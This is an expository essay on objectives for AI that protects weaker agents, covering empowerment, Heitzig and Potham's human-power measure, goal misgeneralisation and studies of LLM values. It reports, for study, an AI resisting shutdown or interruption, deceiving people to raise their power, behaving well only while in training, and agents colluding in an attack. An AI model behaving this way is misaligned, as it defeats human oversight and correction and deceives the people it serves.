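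Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton had described a simpler version of LeCun's own proposal. LeCun would design AI so that it can act only to complete goals people give it, within built-in limits that include submission to humans and empathy. Submission and empathy can conflict when someone orders the AI to harm somebody else, so designers would have to decide which takes priority.

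### Care for sentient life

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans. His reason was that the AI would itself be sentient. He compared this to people's empathy for animals, which he guessed arises because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, since that is efficient.

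Under Sutskever's proposal, a being counts if it is sentient, regardless of its capability. He also suggests where an agent's care for others might come from. But he gives no test for sentience, no coefficients for weighting welfare in the reward, and no rule for combining one being's gain with another's loss.

Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI that cared about sentient life in general might give humans very little. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help. Patel's objection is strongest if the AI adds up welfare. A more inequality-averse rule doesn't remove the objection, because no value of $k$ stops a large population from getting most of the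 resources.

The suggested source of empathy is also doubtful. Modelling someone's feelings accurately is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them, and a good poker player does it without wishing the other players well. An AI might also model its own inner states very differently from how we model ours.

Alamdari and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, Empathetic Q-learning, that implements something like Sutskever's mechanism. Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman designed it in 2019. The agent predicts how another agent will fare by estimating the reward it would get itself if the two swapped places. It can then avoid some harms without being given the other agent's value function. This works only if both agents find at least some of the same things rewarding. For example, an agent that loses no reward when its own power is off overnight would predict no harm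 from switching off a hospital's power.

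## Protecting what other agents are able to do

A designer who uses a caring coefficient has to know what makes other agents better or worse off. Knowing what those agents are able to do is often easier. The designer could instead reward an agent for keeping many outcomes within other agents' reach, and let those agents choose among them.

Suppose the weak system at the solar plant can reach four charging points, and the strong system is about to move a cabinet, which would cut the weak system off from three of them. The strong system doesn't know which charging point the weak system prefers. If it leaves the cabinet where it is, it protects the weak system's interests whichever one that is.

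In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) ask whether an artificial agent can learn to help others without knowing their goals, which are often hard to find out. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) add that people's goals change and may not show in their behaviour. Heitzig and Potham draw on Sen's "capability approach", which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be.

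Options are not the same as welfare, though. Someone who wants only to read in a quiet room gains nothing from a tenth exit, and it is better to remove the option of poisoning a water supply. An agent that protected only options would also have no reason to relieve pain that didn't limit what the sufferer could do.

### Empowerment and choice

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future, which they called empowerment:

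$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \, \mathbb{I}(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(A;S')$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state that follows. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any choice of $p(a)$ can produce.

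An agent in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, has an empowerment of 2 bits because it can choose which of the four rooms it ends up in. If someone locks all the doors, every action has the same result and its empowerment is 0. Its empowerment is also 0 if a machine throws it into one of the four rooms at random, regardless of what the agent does.

Empowerment is hard to compute in large environments. Franzmeyer and colleagues used three simpler measures of what they call choice:

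- Discrete choice counts the states that the other agent could be in after a given number of steps.
- Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is. Four equally likely states give 2 bits, but if one has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, they give about 1.4.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the other agent's next action, which is high when it might do many things and zero when it has only one move it would make.

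The first two measures are easier to compute because they depend only on where the other agent ends up, not on what it did to get there. They can therefore count randomness as freedom. The agent thrown into a random room has 2 bits of entropic choice but no empowerment.

Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded a helper for increasing the choices available to another agent, without telling the helper that agent's goal. In one grid world the helper could open a door for the other agent, and in another it could get out of the way near a dead end. They also tested helpers in level-based foraging and in a game of tag, where the helper could protect the other agent from its pursuers. The helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better.

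The result depended on how far ahead the helper looked. With a short horizon, it could block the other agent's way. Suppose an agent stands in a room of 15 squares, next to a narrow corridor that leads to a much larger room. Within three moves, it can reach 12 squares from where it stands but only 4 from inside the corridor. A helper that looks three moves ahead will keep it out of the corridor. If the helper looks far enough ahead to include the larger room, it will let the agent through.

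Later work has mostly tried to make such measures usable in more complicated settings. For example, Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a way to approximate empowerment for assistants in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). But this research has usually involved one helper and one agent to help. With a third agent present, giving one agent more options may leave another with fewer.

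### When helping one agent disempowers another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied a user, an assistant that works for the user, and a bystander whom the assistant has no instructions to consider. They define the bystander's disempowerment as

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. The reference assistant in the experiments moved at random. Yang and colleagues use "effective" empowerment, which takes the agents' behaviour as given instead of searching for the most informative mixture of actions. In practice they estimated how much the first of an agent's three moves affected where it ended up.

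The experiments used five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere after each success, and the assistant moved the boxes. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence in 100 random layouts at each level of assistant ability.

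| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

No assistant was trying to harm anyone. Some assistants that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never let it out because this didn't help the user. Similar harm could easily come to people living alongside a superintelligence that wasn't hostile to them.

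More capable assistants sometimes did less damage. Those that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often once they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. The choice of objective mattered most for the most capable assistants. Among these, the ones that served the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they treated its movements as noise.

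The 27% in the bottom row may partly reflect how the researchers calculated the user's empowerment. They assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant expected its movements and had less reason to stop them. The table counts how often the bystander lost influence compared with a random assistant, not how much it lost. Results from five-by-five grids, with bystanders who never learned to respond, can show that the problem exists but not how common it would be elsewhere.

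Yang and colleagues also prove a simple condition for when the problem arises. Suppose that, after discounting, a trained assistant takes 20 more actions that help the user and harm the bystander than the reference assistant would. If each such action lowers the bystander's total future empowerment by at least 0.1, the extra actions lower it by at least 2 in total. The bystander is then worse off overall unless the assistant's other actions make up for that loss.

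One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts where agents had to fetch a key before they could enter a goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised it in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The change also raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's.

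Including the bystander therefore helped about half the time, but it left the user worse off. There is no agreed way to set the weights, and an assistant with many bystanders would need to know what each one could do. A plain sum also gives weak protection to whoever has least. If one person has 1 bit and another has 5, an assistant can raise the sum from 6 to 7 by taking the first person's only bit and giving the second person two more.

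### Measuring one person's power

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to prevent that exchange. They start with axioms that a measure of human power should satisfy and work out which formulas meet them. Their setting has an AI system and a fixed group of people. The AI has a model of how the world works and how a person would behave given a particular goal, but it never infers which goal the person has.

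A goal is a set of states in which the person would count it as achieved. The person's ability to attain it, $C$, is 1 if the goal is already achieved. Otherwise it is

$$C(s) = \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}\left[ C(s') \right]$$

where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over what might happen. The discount $\gamma_h$ is a number below 1 that makes a delayed goal count for less. If the world reaches a final state without the goal, $C$ is 0. So $C$ is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. With a discount of 0.9, a goal that is certain in two steps has a $C$ of 0.81.

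The axioms require that $C$ depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, that it be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that it be calculated from its possible values one step later. More complicated formulas would also meet these requirements, but Heitzig and Potham choose this formula for convenience because it is the simplest.

They then combine all of a person's possible goals into that person's power:

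$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \left( C_h^{g} \right)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h^{g}$ is person $h$'s ability to attain goal $g$, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that sets how much reliability matters. Leaving delays aside, someone who can choose among four outcomes with certainty has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If each choice works only half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, and $\zeta$ is 2, the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and the person has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, the same as someone with only one certain outcome.

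The axioms determine this formula in four stages:

1. All goals count alike, unreachable goals make no difference, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power. This forces a sum with one term per goal, though the sum may still pass through some further function.
2. Shifting ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must then grow faster and faster as $C$ rises.
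3. Delaying every goal equally never reverses a comparison. The terms must therefore be powers of $C$, with an exponent $\zeta$ above 1.
4. Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up. Someone who can choose among four jobs and, separately, eight towns has 32 combinations to choose from, which should be 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Only a logarithm does this.

Heitzig and Potham favour a $\zeta$ of 2, which puts complete control and complete helplessness equally far from zero. With $k$ possible outcomes, a person who controls which one happens has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, while a person has $-\log_2 k$ bits if chance alone decides among them with equal probability. Heitzig and Potham also require that at least one possible goal be achieved in every state, which keeps power from falling below zero in their full model.

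The measure $I_h$ differs from empowerment mainly because it accounts for people's mistakes. Empowerment assumes an ideal mixture of actions that people might never use, whereas $I_h$ measures how often a person with a given goal would attain it. For a perfectly rational person making a single choice, with $\zeta$ set to 1 and each outcome as a possible goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that $I_h$ is never below empowerment.

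### Giving priority to those with least power

The next formula combines everyone's power at one moment:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi$, which must be positive, sets how strongly the objective penalizes inequality. Some familiar axioms require that it not matter which person has which level of power, and that a person whose power is the same in two situations not affect the comparison between them. A less common axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person not change $P$. Together, these axioms require a sum with one term per person, where each term approaches zero as that person's power grows without limit.

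Requiring that equal delays never reverse a comparison leaves only three kinds of term. Heitzig and Potham offer two further axioms, either of which is enough to select the term $2^{-\xi I_h}$. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their positions, always raises $P$. The second is that some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person could make up for them. The outer logarithm comes from requiring that power over unrelated parts of life still add up when only one person exists.

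Suppose one person has 1 bit and can choose between 2 outcomes, while another has 5 bits and can choose among 32. In the table, $\xi = 1$.

| First person | Second person | Sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 5 bits | 1/2 + 1/32 = 0.531 | 0.91 |
| 2 bits | 5 bits | 1/4 + 1/32 = 0.281 | 1.83 |
| 1 bit | 6 bits | 1/2 + 1/64 = 0.516 | 0.96 |
| 1 bit | Unlimited | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 bits | Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

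Giving the weaker person one more bit adds only two options but raises $P$ by about 0.92, whereas giving the stronger person one more bit adds 32 options and raises $P$ by about 0.04. While the weaker person has only one bit, $P$ can't rise above 1, however much power the stronger person gains. The exchange that raised the plain sum from 6 to 7 would lower $P$ from 0.91 to about −0.01.

A person's effective number of options is $2^{I_h}$. When $\xi$ is 1, the AI minimises the sum of the reciprocals of these numbers, which is the isoelastic rule with an inequality aversion $k$ of 2. More generally, $k$ is $1 + \xi$, so it is always above 1. If each person's options grow in proportion to the resources they receive, the AI will give more to whoever converts resources into options less efficiently, just as A received 76 of the plant's 100 units of power under the same rule. A utility monster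 can't dominate the total, because each $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and additional power counts for less and less.

The objective fails the stricter check for capability neutrality, because making someone more capable raises $P$ even if their welfare stays the same. A person's power is close to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, except that it covers many goals in the one environment the person is actually in. A clever person will usually have more power than a slower one in the same circumstances, so the AI will give priority to the slower one, which is the opposite of the bias ozb feared. Like any rule with $k$ above 1, the objective also rewards people for hiding their ability.

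The protection of a person's last choice is strong but not absolute. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made good by any gain to $k$ others who have 1 bit each, as long as

$$k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$$

Here $k$ is the number of people, not the inequality aversion. When $\xi$ is 1, the guarantee holds against one other person, but two others could outweigh the loss if each ended up with more than 2 bits. When $\xi$ is 10, it holds against 1,023 others, and $\xi$ would have to be about 33 for it to hold against eight billion. Gains count for less when they go to people who already have plenty of power. With $\xi$ at 1, it would take more than half a million people with 20 bits each to outweigh the same loss, even if they all became infinitely powerful.

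Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by comparing it to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. Someone who thinks a small loss to one person can be worth a great benefit to millions will want a low $\xi$, but no value of $\xi$ completely removes the priority for the weak.

### Adding up time and risk

An AI that looked only at the present could give people power today by using up what they will need tomorrow. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine $P$ over every future moment in a possible course of events, and then over all the courses that events might take:

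$$T = -\log_2 \sum_{u \geq t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t} \, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}, \qquad L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[ 2^{-\rho T} \right]$$

Here $t$ is the present, $u$ runs over future moments, and $\gamma_r$ is the AI's discount on the future. The positive parameters $\eta$ and $\rho$ set its aversion to unevenness over time and to risk. $L$ is the long-term human power that the AI tries to increase.

The axioms about time require that adding the same earlier moment to two futures never change which is better, and that power be better sooner than later. Together they force a constant discount factor below 1. Requiring that equal delays not matter then leaves three options. The AI could add up the discounted values of $P$, favour uneven futures, or favour even ones. Heitzig and Potham choose the last. With $\eta = 1$ and negligible discounting, two periods with a $P$ of 2 give a $T$ of 1, while a period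 at 0 followed by one at 4 gives about −0.09.

The axioms for risk also leave three options, and again the choice is a judgement about what people should want. Heitzig and Potham choose risk aversion. With $\rho$ at 1, an even chance of a $T$ of 0 or 4 gives an $L$ of about 0.91, so the AI prefers a certain $T$ of 1 to a gamble that averages 2. Setting $\rho$ to 1 also lets the AI calculate $L$ one step at a time instead of examining whole futures.

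The AI then chooses actions at random, giving higher probability to those from which it expects more long-term power. If one action scores 1 bit higher than another, the AI is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely to take it, or eight times as likely when $\beta_r$ is 3. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to take the best-scoring action every time, because the score will leave out some aspects of power, and an action may look best only because the model is wrong.

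Designers could use these measures as a limit instead of a goal. The AI could then serve its user by any method, as long as it took only actions that it expected to leave long-term human power no lower than if today's level continued. This limit would suit the assistants in Yang and colleagues' grids, which had one user to serve and others to avoid harming. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a limit might sometimes be impossible to meet.

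### What such a system would probably do

Heitzig and Potham work out the consequences in several simple situations. In one, the AI decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The model of choice is the one that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, with $\beta_h$ as the person's reliability. The best number of options is about

$$\frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

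With a $\beta_h$ of 2 and a $\zeta$ of 2, this is about 6. The person then picks the option they want about 60% of the time and has 1.1 bits of power. With 20 options, they succeed only 28% of the time and their power drops to about 0.65 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could.

The AI will also ask people to confirm important instructions. Suppose a person tells it to do either A or B, says the wrong thing 10% of the time, and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the AI obeys immediately, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because the extra delay and the chance of another mistake outweigh the extra safety.

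People can plan better if they know what the AI will do, so Heitzig and Potham expect it to make binding commitments where it can. They also expect it to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to share resources equally between two people when each unit would add about the same number of bits for either of them. It would hesitate to give someone the means to harm themselves, and even more to give them the means to harm others, because the power they gained might destroy more power later.

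All this is attractive because it comes from one objective, so nobody has to write a separate rule telling the AI to ask before doing something irreversible. But the proofs cover only one person and a few states at a time, and the claims about norms, harm and resources are informal.

### How the objective could go wrong

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper reports no experiments. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier form of the approach, mentions a learning experiment in a grid world. Both papers call for tests in large environments with real people, and the 2026 paper leaves testing and large-scale methods to a planned companion paper.

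This approach also depends on the AI's model of human behaviour. Both papers warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. An AI that overestimated what people could do would think it had empowered them when it had only given them options they couldn't use.

Underestimating people is dangerous too. By the menu formula with $\zeta$ at 2, if a person offered two options has less than about a 71% chance of picking the one they want, the AI does best by offering just one. A superintelligence that underestimated human judgement could therefore take away people's choices while trying to increase their power. Carter's view that respect means not acting on assessments of people's judgement would forbid this, but the objective can't work without those assessments.

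The AI may have a reason to deceive people. Suppose ten farmers share a well in a drought. Each will take extra water if they think the well can stand it, but if they all do, it will run dry. The AI could falsely tell each farmer that the others plan to take so much that one more bucket would empty the well. All ten would then hold back, and all ten would still have water. Heitzig and Potham expect this kind of manipulation where accurate beliefs would leave people less able to attain their goals. They suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about one another and what its own model predicts. This would discourage lies but not rule them out, because a large enough gain in people's power would outweigh the penalty.

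A more direct problem is that the AI will usually disable a button that would destroy it. If the AI makes people more powerful, destroying it disempowers them permanently. It is more willing to be paused, because a working pause button gives a person an additional bit of power, the choice of whether to press it. The AI weighs this against the help the person loses during the pause.

In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power from other sources while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused. They find that the AI will keep the pause button working if it expects the person to use it less than about one time in eleven. However, their calculation raises the number of bits to a power, whereas their formula for $L$ puts the bits in the exponent. Using that formula, with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ at 1 and a discount of 0.99, lowers the limit to about one time in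 a thousand, because losing ten bits divides the person's number of options by about a thousand. An AI of this kind will accept less interruption the more useful it becomes. If it added only 3 bits, the limit would be about one time in seven.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may stop working, or become corrupted and start reducing human power. The possibility of failure would give it a reason not to let people become too dependent on it, and the possibility of corruption would presumably make it more willing to leave them a way to switch it off. How willing would depend on the probability of corruption that designers chose.

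The formulas also create a problem if designers let the list of people change. A person with 5 bits who lives alone gives a $P$ of 5, but adding someone with 1 bit lowers it to 0.91. Every additional person with limited power lowers $P$, so an AI that could influence births would have a reason to prevent them, as under ozb's first penalty for deaths. Killing someone lowers $P$ if the victim stays on the list with no power, but can raise it if the victim comes off the list.

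Time works the same way. With $\eta$ and $\rho$ at 1 and a discount of 0.9, a future that stays at a $P$ of 1 for a hundred steps has an $L$ of about −2.3, compared with 1 for a future that stops after a single step. The calculation in the AI's model must therefore continue past any catastrophe. Heitzig and Potham keep the list of people fixed, and expect questions about population and about who counts as human to arise when the approach is applied very widely.

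Finally, the list includes only humans. The weak system at the solar plant would get no protection unless its power mattered to some person. The formula treats everyone on the list alike, so designers could add other agents, but they would then have to decide which ones to include and how to count copies.

Because the list leaves out AIs, the objective also places no limit on the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI that does research and tells people everything it finds, although only the AI can understand some of the results. People gain a little power and the AI gains much more. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as human power is rising too.

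## Whether concern for weaker agents lasts after training

Designers can reward a strong agent for cooperating, raising others' welfare or protecting their options, and still not know which goal it has learned. A commenter on *half baked alignment idea* thought this problem would defeat ozb's proposal. An agent trained in a world where cooperation is rewarded may notice, after it leaves that world, that it does perfectly well without people. The commenter argued that any generally intelligent agent can update its beliefs, so it will find out that people can't reward or punish it.

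This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in an agent's training and those it meets later. The harm this shift causes depends on why the agent cooperated during training.

### Concern, reciprocity and calculation

Suppose the strong system at the solar plant can give the weak system 5 units of welfare by giving up 1 of its own. During training, the weak system always repays it with work worth 3. Helping leaves the strong system 2 units better off, and it might help for any of these reasons:

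- Concern: it adds the weak system's welfare to its own utility, multiplied by a caring coefficient $c$.
- Reciprocity: it helps those who have helped it or others, and stops helping those who haven't.
- Calculation: it helps whenever it expects to gain.

Nobody watching the training could tell a calculating system from a concerned one. Then the strong system builds a machine that does the weak one's work better. A calculating system stops helping at once, because it would lose 1 and get nothing back. A concerned system values helping at $5c - 1$, so it keeps helping if $c$ is above 1/5. If $c$ is 0.1, it cares about the weak system, but not enough to help.

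A reciprocating system's behavior depends on whether its rule measures results or effort. A system that measures results can't distinguish a partner with nothing to offer from one that refuses to help. Measuring effort means a willing partner still qualifies for help, but someone in a coma does not, because they can't make an effort.

| Situation | Concern, with $c$ above 1/5 | Reciprocity | Calculation |
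|---|---|---|---|
| The weak system repays help | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| It still tries, but its work is worthless | Helps | Helps if effort counts | Stops |
| It can't do anything in return | Helps | Probably stops after a while | Stops |
| It does damage by accident | Helps | May retaliate | Helps if its future work is worth enough |
| It is useful, but can't notice cheating | Doesn't cheat if its loss outweighs the gain | Doesn't cheat if it has behaved well | Cheats |

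Concern can also be conditional. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed a reciprocator that values other agents' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they follow the same rule. A superintelligence's concern would protect people who can do nothing for it only if that concern didn't depend on what people do or can do.

Training an agent on its own payoff does little to encourage concern for weaker agents. In the example, a system with a $c$ of 0 already helps every time, so a higher $c$ doesn't increase its payoff. Concern changes the system's behaviour only when helping would lower its payoff, and training then pushes $c$ down.

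### An agent that learned the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Lauro Langosco and colleagues documented a simple case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often went past it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

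The agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but running to the right had always worked just as well. In the boat race that Gabriel describes, by contrast, the score itself was a poor guide to what the designers wanted.

In ozb's simulated world, almost every agent can help to get food or join an alliance, so "be good to other agents" and "be good to agents who can help or hurt me" would recommend nearly the same behaviour. The two rules could recommend different behaviour towards people who can do little to help or hurt a superintelligence, just as moving the coin separated two goals that had matched during training. The commenter also gave the example of an agent that learns that smiling humans are good. This isn't a bad rule for an agent with little power, but a much more powerful one could take it to extremes.

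### Ways to make concern last

ozb's answer was to keep the agent's conscience fixed after training and let only its brain go on learning. New beliefs would then change its plans but not its goals. This does answer the commenter's dilemma, because the agent could learn that people were powerless and still want to treat them well. But fixing the conscience preserves whatever goal the training produced. If the agent learned to stay on good terms with anyone who could hit back, it will apply that rule to people who can't. The CoinRun agent didn't need to learn anything new to go wrong, either. The network was the same as before, and only the levels had changed.

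The conscience would also depend on the brain to describe what was happening. A clever brain might get approval for cutting off a town's electricity by describing it as maintenance. The commenter doubted that a conscience from a simulation could set sensible goals for a language model in real life unless the simulation were realistic enough.

Training on many kinds of partner is more promising. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent went for the coin much more reliably if even a small share of the training levels had it in random places. Designers could similarly include some powerless agents in training, but what the strong agent learned from them would depend on its reward. If one partner in twenty can't return help and only the agent's own payoff counts, helping everyone earns it 0.05 less per meeting than ignoring the powerless, so it learns to ignore them. If the reward also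 includes the partner's welfare with a coefficient above 1/5, helping the powerless increases the agent's reward, so it learns to help them.

Designers could also give agents chances to cheat during training and penalise those that do. This works until an agent can recognise that it is in training. A calculating agent would then behave well during training and cheat afterwards.

ozb worried that good treatment might not carry over to humans, who differ from the simulated agents and may be unusually belligerent. Random visible traits might stop an agent from discriminating by looks but, as with cliques, not by intelligence. Designers could break the link between intelligence and usefulness inside the simulation, for example with equal tokens, but the agent could learn it again outside.

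Another commenter wanted cooperation to be more rewarding than defection in the real world too, and ozb agreed. Unlike a fixed conscience, this incentive works on an agent that only calculates its own advantage. In the solar plant example, such an agent keeps helping as long as the chance of its help being returned is above 1/3. Laws, audits and competing systems could perhaps keep the chance above that level for AIs of roughly human ability. These checks are least likely to work on a system that people can neither catch nor punish, which is the case ozb's proposal was meant to address.

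ozb would also rely on AIs to keep each other in check, but this protects people only if the AIs doing the checking care about people. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had cooperated with one another in an attack on an outside company. AIs can evidently be helpful to each other without extending the same treatment to anyone else.

### Human kindness as a precedent

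People are the main evidence that concern for the powerless can develop. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet many people care about strangers and animals that will never repay them. ozb's point that altruism is hard to fake is one argument for optimism about this kind of training. Optimists also argue that our ancestors had little direct incentive to help other species, so an environment that rewarded help strongly and directly should produce more altruism than people have.

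Evolution gave people simple likings, such as for sugar and big eyes, and few of them think about spreading their genes when they eat cake or pick up a baby. A trained agent might similarly learn early that killing other agents is bad, and keep that aversion when it no longer increases its reward. This weakens the argument that training reduces concern for weaker agents to zero, because a limited learner may find it easier to like its partners than to work out how useful each one is.

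Human altruism is inconsistent. We care more about kittens than pigs, and more about suffering we can see than suffering we can't. Most people have nothing against beetles but would still destroy a nest that was in their way. If a superintelligence cared about us as much as the average person cares about beetles, we would be in serious danger. The commenter made a similar point by asking whether we would give nuclear codes to a random person.

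ozb didn't think ordinary human altruism was enough, and proposed to "put our thumbs on the scale" by making cooperation very rewarding and competition for resources rare. The commenter replied that agents might later find themselves in a world with small rewards for cooperation and a lot of competition. The more generous the training world is, the larger this shift becomes.

Human kindness shows that a process can produce concern for the powerless without aiming at it. It is much weaker evidence of how strong that concern would be in an AI. People evolved while raising helpless children and living among relatives, and nobody knows how much of our kindness depends on those conditions.

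### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human attitudes toward others without being trained in a simulated society. The Concordia contest, whose results Smith and colleagues reported in December 2025, tested whether agents built on such a model could cooperate in situations they had not seen. It drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

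Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones. These involved haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing games on a reality show. In some tests, most of the other players ran the same agent, while in others the agent was a newcomer among players with a different strategy.

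The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score in each scenario to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline "rational agent". Agents typically scored ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests some had adapted too closely to those scenarios.

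These results support the worry that cooperative behaviour may not last when the setting changes. But Gemma 2 was a small model even then, and some of its failures came from producing irrelevant text or losing track of its task. Most of the contest's scenarios also kept the incentive to cooperate, so the scores are little help in predicting how an agent would treat a partner with nothing to offer.

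### Trading off people and AIs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models value. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, made them choose one from each pair, and looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. To compare different kinds of good, such as lives saved in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each good $X$:

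$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

$N$ is the quantity, and $a_X$ and $b_X$ are set so that the curve fits the model's choices. If $a_X$ is 1 for two countries but $b_X$ is 2.3 higher for one of them, saving one life in that country has the same utility as saving ten in the other, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3.

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' well-being above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues called this selfish. The comparison didn't vary how capable the people or AIs were, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o valued AIs because they were capable.

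Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. This might help concern for weaker agents last if a model had already acquired it, but would make mistakes harder to correct. They caution that the result doesn't show today's models actively resisting such changes.

Later work casts doubt on the exact exchange rates. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale and chose the middle option, "No preference", every time. On a four-point scale without that option, it again favoured some countries over others. This is a good reason not to read much into a forced choice between countries. However, the test didn't compare people with AIs, and an agent with only one dose of medicine has to choose who gets it.

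Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model compared 50 outcomes both with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and 3.68 times for Claude.

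In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. In the video script it did this for two regions, and in the other three contexts for none. Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model's preferences had shifted or only its guess about what the user expected. Either way, designers who measured its concern for people in one context would learn less than they hoped about its concern in another.

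In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) questioned whether the choices reflect coherent values. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven versions.

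| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a drop from 50% to 48% between two neighbouring versions counts as a failure. Still, the largest model did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit the idea that values simply become more coherent as models grow. Time to reason mattered more than model size. If a model doesn't prefer more of a good thing to less, we can't conclude much from the exact weight it seems to give someone's welfare.

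### Varying intelligence separately from species

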